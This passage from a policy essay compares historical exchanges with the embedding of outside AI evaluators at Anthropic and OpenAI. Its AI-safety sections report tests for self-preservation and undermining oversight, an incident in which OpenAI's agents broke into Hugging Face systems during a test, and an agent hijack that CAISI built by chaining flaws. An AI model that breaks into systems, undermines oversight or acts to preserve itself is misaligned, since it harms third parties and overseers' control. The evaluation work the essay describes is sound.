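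The Boxer Indemnity scholarships had their own income. After the Boxer Rebellion, China had to pay large sums to foreign powers, and the American share exceeded what the United States had first claimed. Liang Cheng, a former Mission student who was by then China's minister to Washington, campaigned for the United States to return the difference. In 1908 Congress agreed to give back nearly $12 million, which went towards educating Chinese students in the United States.

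The scholarships began in 1909 and were funded by instalments of a debt that China already owed, so they did not depend on annual budget decisions. A preparatory school opened in Beijing in April 1911, less than six months before the revolution that overthrew the dynasty. It later became Tsinghua University, and its first president was Tang Guoan, another of the boys recalled in 1881. The scholarships continued for decades after the dynasty fell. One count is about 1,300 students up to 1937, when Japan's invasion interrupted the programme, while Rhoads gives about 1,600 by the mid-1920s.

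Because its money did not come from the Chinese budget, the programme depended on the United States. Chinese officials had proposed spending the money inside China, but the settlement followed American terms. The president of the University of Illinois had urged the White House to educate young Chinese for the moral, intellectual and commercial influence it would bring. A Chinese institute that heard a similar argument for an AI fellowship today would have good reason to refuse the money.

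American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange in the mid-1990s. Their scientists worked together on tracking and guarding nuclear material, and demonstrated some of the methods in Beijing in 1998. The exchange ended amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. A committee of the US House of Representatives made these accusations in the Cox report, whose public version came out in May 1999. The report treated scientific contacts as one way China gathered information, but its main accusations were not about the quality of the joint work. Once the accusations were public, neither government could easily defend visits between the laboratories. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, and a joint training centre opened in Beijing in 2016.

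In July 2020 President Trump ended the Fulbright programme, the US government's main academic exchange, in China and Hong Kong. He used one clause of an executive order responding to the national security law Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong two weeks earlier. The clause applied only to future exchanges, in both directions. He did not claim in the order that the scholars or their projects had failed.

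| Programme | Who could end it | What led to its end | Did performance matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Educational Mission | The Chinese government | Fears about Westernised students, and Li's loss of interest | Critics said so, but nobody tested their claims |
| Japanese students in the United States | The Japanese government | Cost and weak academic work | Yes |
| Boxer Indemnity scholarships | The United States, by changing the terms, or China, by refusing to take part | War with Japan | No |
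| Nuclear laboratory exchange | Either government | Accusations of spying | Not the quality of the joint work |
| Fulbright in China and Hong Kong | The US president, or China by refusing visas or permission | The dispute over Hong Kong | No |

Most of these cases are well known because they ended dramatically, so they cannot provide an estimate of h. They do suggest that good results offer limited protection. Even if an organiser can prove that every participant learned a great deal, a quarrel about something else can still threaten the programme.

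### Protections, and which could have helped in 1881

Short stays would have helped the Mission a great deal, but only with older students. A boy of 12 who speaks no English cannot become an engineer in three years. The Chinese government already had a better model. In 1877 it sent 26 students from the naval school in Fuzhou to Britain and France, nearly all for three years. Their shorter absence probably also gave critics less to complain about. The Boxer scholars were older too, and attended their preparatory school in China. An AI exchange can similarly teach software and test methods online before anyone travels.

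**A right to finish** means that current participants may complete their stay even if the programme ends for everyone else. It works best against cancellation by the host, as the wording of the Fulbright order shows. It is much weaker against recall, because the sending side has power over a participant's job, passport and family. Even so, if the rules of 1872 had let students in college finish their degrees, Li could have offered his critics an end to the Mission without wasting the money already spent, and he seems to have been looking for something like this. The 43 students in college would have needed at most four more years to complete a first degree.

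**Money paid in advance** would have weakened the complaint about cost, but not the one about Westernisation. Private money did let two students stay in America. In 1880 the Mission dismissed Rong Kui and Tan Yaoxun, partly over their Christianity, and ordered them home. They slipped away from their party at Springfield, Massachusetts, and went on to college. Yung Wing secretly offered Rong $700 a year if he agreed to repay it when he could and to offer his services to the Chinese government after graduating.

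Before the visit, an AI exchange can openly deposit money for the visitors' remaining salaries, rent and fares home with a neutral bank. It should not plan for secret payments or escapes, because these would justify suspicions about it. If each visitor hypothetically cost $9,000 a month, a three-month stay for ten visitors would require $270,000.

Using several hosts protects a programme if one of them refuses its participants. The Mission had dozens of host families and schools, but all of them were in one country and under one Chinese office, so a single order withdrew every student. If the Mission had also had places in Europe, the refusals at West Point and Annapolis would have been much less damaging.

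Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk of recall is 10% and each host country has an independent 10% risk of cancelling. With one host country, the programme has a 19% chance of ending within a year (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With two, the chance falls to about 11%, because cancellation would end the programme only if both countries cancelled in the same year. Adding a third hardly helps, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from recall. Two host institutions in the same country give much less protection, because the same government can close both.

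**Support from more than one faction at home** was the protection the Mission lacked most. After Zeng's death it depended heavily on Li. None of the 120 boys was Manchu, although Manchus, the ruling ethnic group, were eligible, and few came from families of scholar-officials, so hardly anyone at court would have had a son or nephew in the programme. The Japanese students of the same period came mostly from noble and samurai families, which may help explain why their government repaired its programme instead of abandoning it.

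A Chinese AI institute could seek backing from a science ministry, a security body and a leading university, and offer each something it wants. This takes time, and the security body may ask for reports that the host would never accept. But it is better to find this out before the visit than to have the security body attack the programme later.

The Mission's critics had a supporter inside it, Wu, but putting him in charge while he sent his complaints to China privately was the worst arrangement. A sceptical reviewer is useful only if the organisers see the criticism and can answer it. If Li had sent two people to examine the students in 1879, one friendly to the Mission and one hostile, he would at least have known how good their Chinese was.

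**Useful output at every stage** might have saved the Mission even without wider support. In its first nine years, China received little from it besides bills, complaints and a few students sent home in disgrace. Li was by then setting up the telegraph, naval and medical schools that would soon take in the returnees. Rhoads suggests the students' return may have been timed to the start of those projects. If ten of the older students had gone home in 1879 to teach English and mathematics, Li would have had something to show for the expense, and perhaps a reason to leave the rest abroad.

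The best combination of measures for 1881 would have been to send older students on three- or four-year courses, some of them in Europe, and to have a few return every year to jobs that powerful officials wanted filled. A right to finish their courses would also have helped. More money and a grander building in Hartford would probably have changed very little.

### If the order comes in week seven

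In a made-up case, the Beijing tester is seven weeks into her three months in London when her employer tells her to be home by Friday. What she can take with her depends on decisions the two institutes made before she arrived.

They divided her project into three parts of four weeks each. By the end of week four she had finished a short guide to recognising badly set-up tests, and both institutes can already use it. The second part, a comparison of failed runs on two public models, is about three-quarters done. Every Friday the reviewers have cleared that week's code, notes and list of failed attempts, and both institutes have kept a copy. She therefore doesn't have to copy files in a hurry on her last evening, which would alarm a security officer.

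The London team closes her accounts, pays for the flight from the money set aside and gives her a letter stating what she worked on and which systems she used. It makes no announcement and does not press her for the reason. If her employer agrees, the two sides finish the comparison by video call; otherwise, each has enough to finish it separately.

If the British government cancels the visit instead, the institute should ask it to let her finish her remaining five weeks, and point out that she has access only to public models. A second host in Singapore might take her for the rest of that time, but she would need new permissions, and five weeks is very little time to get them.

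If she is also afraid to go home, the London institute should put her in touch with an independent lawyer, because its interest in continuing the exchange conflicts with hers. It should not hide her, urge her to stay, or press her to leave for the sake of the next group of visitors.

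## Exchanges between competing companies

A researcher on loan from one Californian AI company to another would need no exit approval, though export rules would still apply to foreign staff. The two companies would sign a contract instead of relying on a treaty. A company that pulls out of a signed project early may have to pay damages, whereas no court could have made the Chinese government let its students finish in 1881. The contract can also settle who owns the results and who may publish them. It is less useful after a leak, because a court can award money but the rival's engineers will still know the training method.

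The main obstacles to these exchanges are trade secrets, competition law and the risk that one company will hire the other's staff. In American law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A company that let a rival's researcher read its training code without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. The visitor's employer also takes a risk, because if it later launches something similar, it may have to show in court that its own staff had the idea. Its lawyers may therefore want the visitor to see as little as possible.

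Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Safety researchers who compare how two public models behave in a test are unlikely to get into legal trouble. But if they compare launch dates, or their employers agree to delay their next models, the authorities might treat it as collusion even if the motive is safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

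A three-month visit also gives the host company time to assess and recruit the visitor. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so the home company could easily lose its visitor to the host. Agreeing not to hire each other's staff would be legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other companies over promises not to approach each other's staff. A promise that covers only the visitors, and only during a genuine joint project, would be easier to defend but would still need a lawyer's approval.

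### How deep the access goes

Competing companies have the least contact when one publishes a test and its rivals run it. They have more when one tests another's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. An outsider can also review a company's safety report using some of the unpublished evidence behind it. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for Anthropic in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal tests and a staff survey.

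For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning those models write before answering.

Some exchanges go further and bring outside researchers onto a company's premises. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could see internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Embedded evaluators have continuing access, which is more than any other arrangement has offered so far.

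Competing companies deal with each other directly only in the two shallowest forms of exchange. In the deeper forms, they have given access to a neutral body instead. There is no known case of one leading AI company lending a safety researcher to another.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own safety tests on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran its own on Anthropic's that summer. Both published their results on 27 August. Each used the other's public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models because these would have interfered with the tests. Neither company needed the other's weights or training data, and no staff had to move.

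*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly with an AI agent that invented awkward situations and held thousands of simulated conversations. A Claude model then scored the behaviour, in nearly all cases without being told which model had produced it. The researchers looked for flattery, help with crimes, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine human oversight.

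Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, often after just a simple direct request. All the models from both companies except o3 were somewhat too eager to please.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more false statements.

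Anthropic had a commercial reason to make OpenAI look bad, so its praise for o3 is fairly credible. The two companies also showed each other their results before publication, so each could correct misunderstandings. But the comparisons are rough. Human testers had written some of OpenAI's trick conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which may partly explain why Claude did well.

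Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing software did not work well with that model, and it skipped tests that required reading a model's private reasoning. Better software and wider permissions would have solved both problems, but a visit alone would not have. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and mainly wanted more standardised software for the next round.

The more serious limitation is that the exercise covered only released models. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. A rival that tests a public model learns how it behaves, but not whether its developer ignored a warning during training.

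### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine both its finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. One of his reasons was that in July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

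Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the AI scheme look better than it is, because an AI company that has volunteered can choose its evaluators and send them away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that evaluators would make it easier for companies to set voluntary standards together. If two companies each promise not to train a stronger model until it passes a certain test, neither will wait long unless it believes the other is waiting too. An evaluator inside each company could confirm that both are waiting without showing either the other's work, though the promise might still need clearance under competition law.

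Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors, a pledge Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of future American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

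### What the companies have done since

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on removing narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

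Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had already done work for AI companies. The table compares the best-documented agreement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
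|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Permanent, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after OpenAI is told |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material that OpenAI holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
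| Publication | No veto; narrow cuts, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can request cuts, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to staff until OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it, according to Apollo's announcement. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, another of the four, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

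OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they could see what employees tell each other (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It also reports that OpenAI admitted METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

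Formal access is of little use if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, some of their former colleagues will probably now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

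It is too early to judge the results. As of 5 November, METR's *Updates* listed two external reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing labelled as the work of the embedded team.

### A neutral evaluator or a rival's employee?

A neutral evaluator is not clearly more independent than a rival company. A rival's employees want to find faults and do not depend on the host's goodwill for their living. But their employer profits from a damaging report, and two companies that inspect each other may quietly agree to be lenient. A neutral evaluator has no product to sell, but it needs an invitation to do its work, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose whom they invite.

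Money can further weaken the evaluators' independence. They stay on their own organisations' payrolls, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself requires evaluators not to depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with paying Faculty.

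A rival's engineers have an advantage in skill because they train leading models every day and know the shortcuts. Neutral bodies can hire such people. Beth Barnes, for example, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI before she founded METR (Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*). Government institutes can also be highly skilled. US CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

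Neutral bodies lack time and staff more than they lack talent. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

The clearest advantage of a neutral body over direct exchanges is in preventing leaks. If four companies each posted one employee to each of the others, there would be 12 postings, and every company's secrets would reach three rivals. A neutral body would need only four postings, one at each company. The companies still worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other firms, and METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. But a neutral body that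 works with all four companies is also an attractive target for thieves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Competing companies should keep testing each other's released models, because they bring skill and fresh ideas at little risk. Neutral evaluators are the better choice for unreleased models and training, but they do not fully replace an exchange. If an evaluator learns a better way to test a model at Anthropic and cannot publish it, testers at OpenAI do not learn it.

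### Could the model cross the US–China border?

China already has a form of inspection. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, compared its rules with Amodei's proposal in an interview with The Indian Express. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has legal duties that extend to training, and regulators may inspect its training data and algorithms. Some companies must also pass a security assessment before launch. But no outside evaluator works continuously inside a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which is only guidance, recommends that developers check safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk.

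A Chinese regulator therefore has a legal power that METR lacks, but METR can watch work in progress and notice problems that nobody would have thought to ask about. The Chinese duties also apply only when a company offers a service to the public. Zhao notes that just releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering one. A model that a company uses only internally also seems to be exempt. Embedded evaluators would be most useful in these two cases.

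Sending METR to DeepSeek, or a Chinese evaluator to Anthropic, is very unlikely for now. A company that will not show its model architecture to an American nonprofit is unlikely to host someone from Beijing. Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI involved only talks. Chinese officials have also seen the proposal as part of a plan to keep China behind, since Amodei pairs it with tighter limits on chip sales. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

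Each country could instead place its own evaluators in its own companies, and the two countries could agree on what the evaluators check. For example, every three months both teams could report whether the company continued any training run after its own monitors raised a serious alarm. They would publish "yes", "no" or "could not check".

The US and Chinese governments would each have little reason to believe a "no" from the other country's team. The two teams could build some confidence by practising together, as in the compute-verification workshop, on invented company records with a few hidden violations. Each would then know how good the other is at catching violations, but not whether the other's government would let it report them. At first, "could not check" may be the most informative answer, because an evaluator who never gives it is probably not free to do so.

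## Judging whether a programme works

An exchange can fill all its places and leak no secrets without changing how either side tests its models. To find out whether it achieved anything, the partners need to look separately at four results: activity, learning, changed practice at home and changed relations between the sides. The table applies these to the Beijing tester's three months in London.

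| Result | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | She came and worked beside the testers, as agreed | A press release about the visit |
| Learning | She diagnoses failed tests better than she did before | She says she learned a lot |
| Changed practice | Her institute uses the method in real tests, even when she is away | She gave a talk about it |
| Changed relations | Beijing asks London about an odd result and gets a quick, honest answer | The two directors praise each other |

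### Fifty thousand visitors

Activity is the easiest of the four to count. In November 2023 China announced that it would invite 50,000 young Americans to visit or study over five years. It reached the target two and a half years early, according to Global Times (2026), with visitors from all 50 states. Some took language or academic courses, while others played sports or toured Baidu's technology park. Twenty Chinese and American students sailed from Hong Kong to Shanghai and held a mock negotiation on mercury pollution.

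The headcount counts all these visits equally. If each visitor stayed a week, the programme provided about 960 years of contact in total, and if each stayed ten weeks, about 9,600. But even the total time would not show what effect the visits had. The article says that many visitors went on following developments in China and that some took up Chinese, but it doesn't say how many, or how many would have done so anyway. Places on one trip for about 160 Harvard students sold out in less than a minute, which shows that students wanted to go. To find an effect, someone would have to ask the same questions of the visitors and of similar Americans who had not gone.

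### Changing practice at Russian nuclear sites

Good measurements of learning are rare. The sapphire physicists had one, because the Glasgow group could compare its readings before and after Checkhov's visits. The much larger cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories produced better evidence about practice than about learning.

U.S.-Russian nuclear cooperation began in 1992, after the Soviet collapse had put enough material for tens of thousands of nuclear weapons at risk, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, collected participants' accounts of the work in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). Roth predicts in a review that the book will remain the standard reference for years. It is a good source on how the scientists overcame obstacles, but people who devoted years to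 a project are poor judges of whether it was worth the money. Hecker was himself a leading participant and publicly advocated such cooperation in *Nuclear cooperation essential*.

Official audits are a useful check, and the early ones show how a count of finished work can mislead. By February 2000 the US Department of Energy had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them (34%), but those 113 held only about 7% of the nuclear material (GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000)). A year later, GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001) put the figures at 115 buildings and about 32% of the material in Russia. The share probably rose mainly because the later figures included partly finished systems. The auditors also found that the department had no way of monitoring whether the systems worked once installed.

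In 2006 the department switched from reporting the share of material it had secured to reporting the number of buildings. It soon claimed to have secured 175 buildings, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that work remained unfinished at 51 of them. A building could count as secured once it had bricked-up windows and stronger doors, even if its motion detectors had not yet been installed. Russia had also refused access to two sites that helped make warheads and held hundreds of tonnes of material, so the joint plan left them out. An AI exchange could make the same mistake if it reported how many laboratories had adopted a test while the most important laboratory refused to take part.

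The department's later ratings came closer to measuring practice. American project teams rated 25 Russian sites on seven points, including whether a site trained its own staff, followed written procedures and found and corrected its own faults. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 2020) compared the ratings GAO had reported in 2010 with the latest ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half, and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half. Sites improved most in organising and planning their security work.

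This is fairly good evidence that the sites changed how they worked, but weaker evidence about why. There were no comparable sites outside the programme, and the teams were rating work they had helped to carry out. The training also came with fences, cameras and more than $1 billion of American money, so nobody can say how much of the change the training caused. GAO's only evidence of learning came from American laboratory staff, who said visits to US facilities had helped Russians understand modern security systems. The staff were well placed to notice this but did not test anyone.

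No one outside Russia knows how well the changes lasted, either. Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in December 2014, in response to sanctions over Ukraine, and few Americans have visited the sites since. Experts outside government told GAO that the sites were probably still protected against intruders but not adequately against theft by staff. An AI exchange could prepare for such a break by having each institute publish its test procedures every year, so that outsiders could see whether a method was still in use after the visits stopped.

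The Russian case is a poor guide to whether a leading AI company would accept outside help. Russian laboratories in the 1990s needed money, which gave them a strong reason to let Americans in. Leading AI companies can pay for their own tests, so an exchange has to offer them something else, such as a skill they lack or a credible way to show a rival that they are keeping a promise.

### What grants did to scientists' choices

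Western governments also worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. To prevent this, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow and a sister centre in Kyiv gave them research grants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). These grants, though not an exchange, show how hard it is to measure what scientists decide to do after receiving foreign support.

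The best-known test of the idea is a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Half of them had received Western grants. About a fifth of the whole sample said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest (Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball).

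The gap is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who already preferred to work with the West may have been more likely both to apply for its money and to rule out North Korea. It would be fairer to compare recipients with rejected applicants, since both groups wanted a grant. However, the survey included only about 70 rejected applicants, and the lecture summary combines them with scientists who had never applied. According to the summary, recipients of Western grants were also less likely to consider such a move than scientists who had only Russian grants. This counts against the idea that any successful scientist would have given the same answer.

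The survey had other weaknesses. Russia's atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into its institutes, so they missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The ISTC programme paid for the survey, which partly evaluated the programme's own work. The survey also relied on scientists to say what they would consider doing, which some may have hidden and most would never have done. Data on how many scientists actually moved would be better, but even for the Soviet biological weapons programme, nobody knows how many went to countries of concern, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

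A lower average can also leave most of the danger in place. If the grants did cut the share from 25% to 12%, the number willing to go among 1,000 scientists would fall from 250 to 120. The National Academies pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage.

Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, had a better way to separate the effect of a grant from the kind of person who gets one. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist in the former Soviet Union. More than 28,000 scientists received money. To qualify, an applicant needed at least three papers in certain journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below that line, who were probably much alike except that only those above it could get the grant.

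For scientists near the line, the grants more than doubled the number of papers they later published and made them more likely to stay in science. This is strong evidence about those scientists, but not about the stars, who were far above the line. In an earlier version of the study, Ganguli (2011) found that the $500 grants seemed to keep some scientists from emigrating, but only in Moscow. A larger grant to the teams of the best scientists seemed to make emigration easier, probably because it kept them productive enough to attract foreign employers. An exchange that makes its trainees better at their work could also make it easier for them to emigrate.

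The benefit will not be as large at leading AI companies. Ganguli attributes its size to the lack of other funding, and notes that studies of research grants in richer settings usually find very little effect. The benefit might be somewhat closer to that size at a university group doing safety research on a small budget. The method is also hard to copy, because an exchange with 20 places would have only a few applicants just above and just below its pass mark.

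### What a stay abroad does to attitudes

Many supporters of exchange hope it will make rivals less afraid of each other. Jones tested this idea in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014) by surveying 571 American students at eleven universities in December 2008 and January 2009. Of these, 286 had just returned from a term abroad and 285 were about to leave for one. Both groups had chosen to study abroad, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that students who go differ from those who stay home. Both also answered at the same time, so news events should have affected them about equally.

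The students rated how threatening they would find their host country if it overtook the United States in three ways. The scale ran from 1 (not threatening) to 7 (very threatening).

| If the host country ... | About to leave | Just returned |
|---|---|---|
| became an economic superpower | 3.22 | 2.84 |
| had a more advanced military | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| developed the next generation of nuclear weapons | 4.26 | 3.63 |

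The returned students were less worried in all three cases, although only the nuclear result stayed clearly significant after Jones controlled for differences such as subject and destination. But they felt no warmer towards the host country's culture than the other group did, and believed they shared fewer values with its people. They were also prouder of being American, without thinking the United States superior to other countries. Jones suggests that people may come to see cultural differences as real but harmless.

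The design provides good evidence of what a term abroad did to these students, but much weaker evidence of what time in a rival country would do to AI researchers. The most popular destinations were Spain, France, Italy and Britain, and it is easier to stop worrying about Spain having nuclear weapons than about China having them. Too few students went to any one country for Jones to draw reliable conclusions about it. All the returned students answered within weeks of coming home, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

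A lower sense of threat is also not always a good result. A visitor who finds that a laboratory ignores alarming test results should go home more worried. A programme that sends people to judge a rival's seriousness should therefore measure whether their judgements become more accurate. Before and after the visit, participants could predict outcomes that can later be checked, such as whether the host will publish a particular test or delay a release because of one. Evaluators would then compare these predictions with those of colleagues who stayed at home.

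Relations between institutions need to be measured separately, because friendly individuals may not be free to help each other. American and Russian laboratories had worked together for two decades when the Russian government ended nearly all of the cooperation. The contacts may still have improved relations, but no one can observe what would have happened without them. An AI exchange could at least run a small test in which each institute occasionally sends the other a harmless technical question through the agreed channel and records how long a useful answer takes. If former participants answer in a day and other staff take three weeks, the exchange has probably made a practical difference.

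### Offering places by lottery

Ganguli and Jones both had to find two similar groups after the event. The organisers of a new programme can create such groups in advance. Suppose 40 testers qualify for 20 places. The organisers could offer the places by lottery and use the 20 people who miss out as the control group. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in things nobody can measure well, such as ambition. Any later difference between them comes from the programme or from chance.

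The evaluation would have five steps:

1. Both sides agree on the pass mark, and each government makes any refusals before the draw. Neither can then pick off a winner who seems likely to learn too much.
2. All 40 applicants take a practical test. Each gets ten failed runs of a harmless model and has to say which failures came from a badly set-up test.
3. The organisers draw the 20 winners, who then make their visits.
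4. A year after the visits, all 40 people take a similar test, and the markers do not know who travelled. An interviewer asks both groups which methods they used in the past month, where they learned them and whom they would call about a strange result.
5. The evaluators count the methods that each home institute has adopted. A method counts if the institute has used it in at least two real tests, and if someone who did not travel can run it.

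People in the control group have little reason to sit a test for a programme that rejected them. The alumni surveys of the safety fellowships showed how much the results can depend on who replies. The organisers could promise the controls places in the next round, which would start after their interviews. A waiting list would give them a reason to stay in touch and make them much like the students in Jones's study who were about to leave.

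If China refuses exit approval to 6 of the 20 winners after the draw, the evaluators should still include those six in the winners' results. Officials do not refuse people at random, so leaving them out would bring back the selection bias that the lottery was meant to remove. But with only 14 of the 20 travelling, the average effect across the group falls to 70% of the effect on those who travel, and the evaluators would need about twice as many people to detect it (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2).

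A successful participant may also teach colleagues in the control group. This is an intended effect of the programme, but it makes the two groups more alike, so comparing them understates the benefit. Applicants from the same team should therefore be accepted or rejected together. That leaves fewer independent cases, which is a real drawback when there are only 40 people.

A lottery may give some places to weaker candidates, as some organisers will object, but this matters little for a course in testing methods, because everyone in the draw has passed the qualifying test and it will not rank them very precisely. A lottery makes less sense for choosing a crisis contact or a future inspector, because perhaps only two people in the country would be suitable.

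### What 40 people can show

Even a perfect lottery with 20 participants and 20 controls can detect only a large difference. Suppose that a year later 10 of the participants and 5 of the controls are using the new method at work. If the programme had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 19% of the time. The usual standard requires that probability to be below 5%, so at least 13 of the participants would have to be using the method. To have an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the programme would need to raise the true rate of use from 25% to nearly 75%.

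Scores and ratings have the same problem. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of the scores). With 20 in each group, that is 0.89. Jones found a drop in nuclear threat of about 0.37 standard deviations. A study would need about 115 people in each group, or six rounds of this programme, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. A single round would have only about a one in five chance.

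The evaluators can learn more from a small sample by choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group could do. If no control can reproduce a certain difficult test result, 5 successes among the 20 participants are enough to show a difference. Similarly, the sapphire case was convincing with a single group because no Western group had matched the Russian readings before. However, a task hard enough to separate the groups may not test the skill the institute needs most.

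Interviews can add information missing from the numbers. For each method an institute adopts, evaluators can ask who brought it back, what the institute did before, and whether it was already planning the change. If three control institutes picked up the same method from a published paper, the institute probably didn't need to send anyone on the programme to learn it. Several programmes could also ask the same questions and combine their results, if they teach roughly the same thing.

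### Signs of failure

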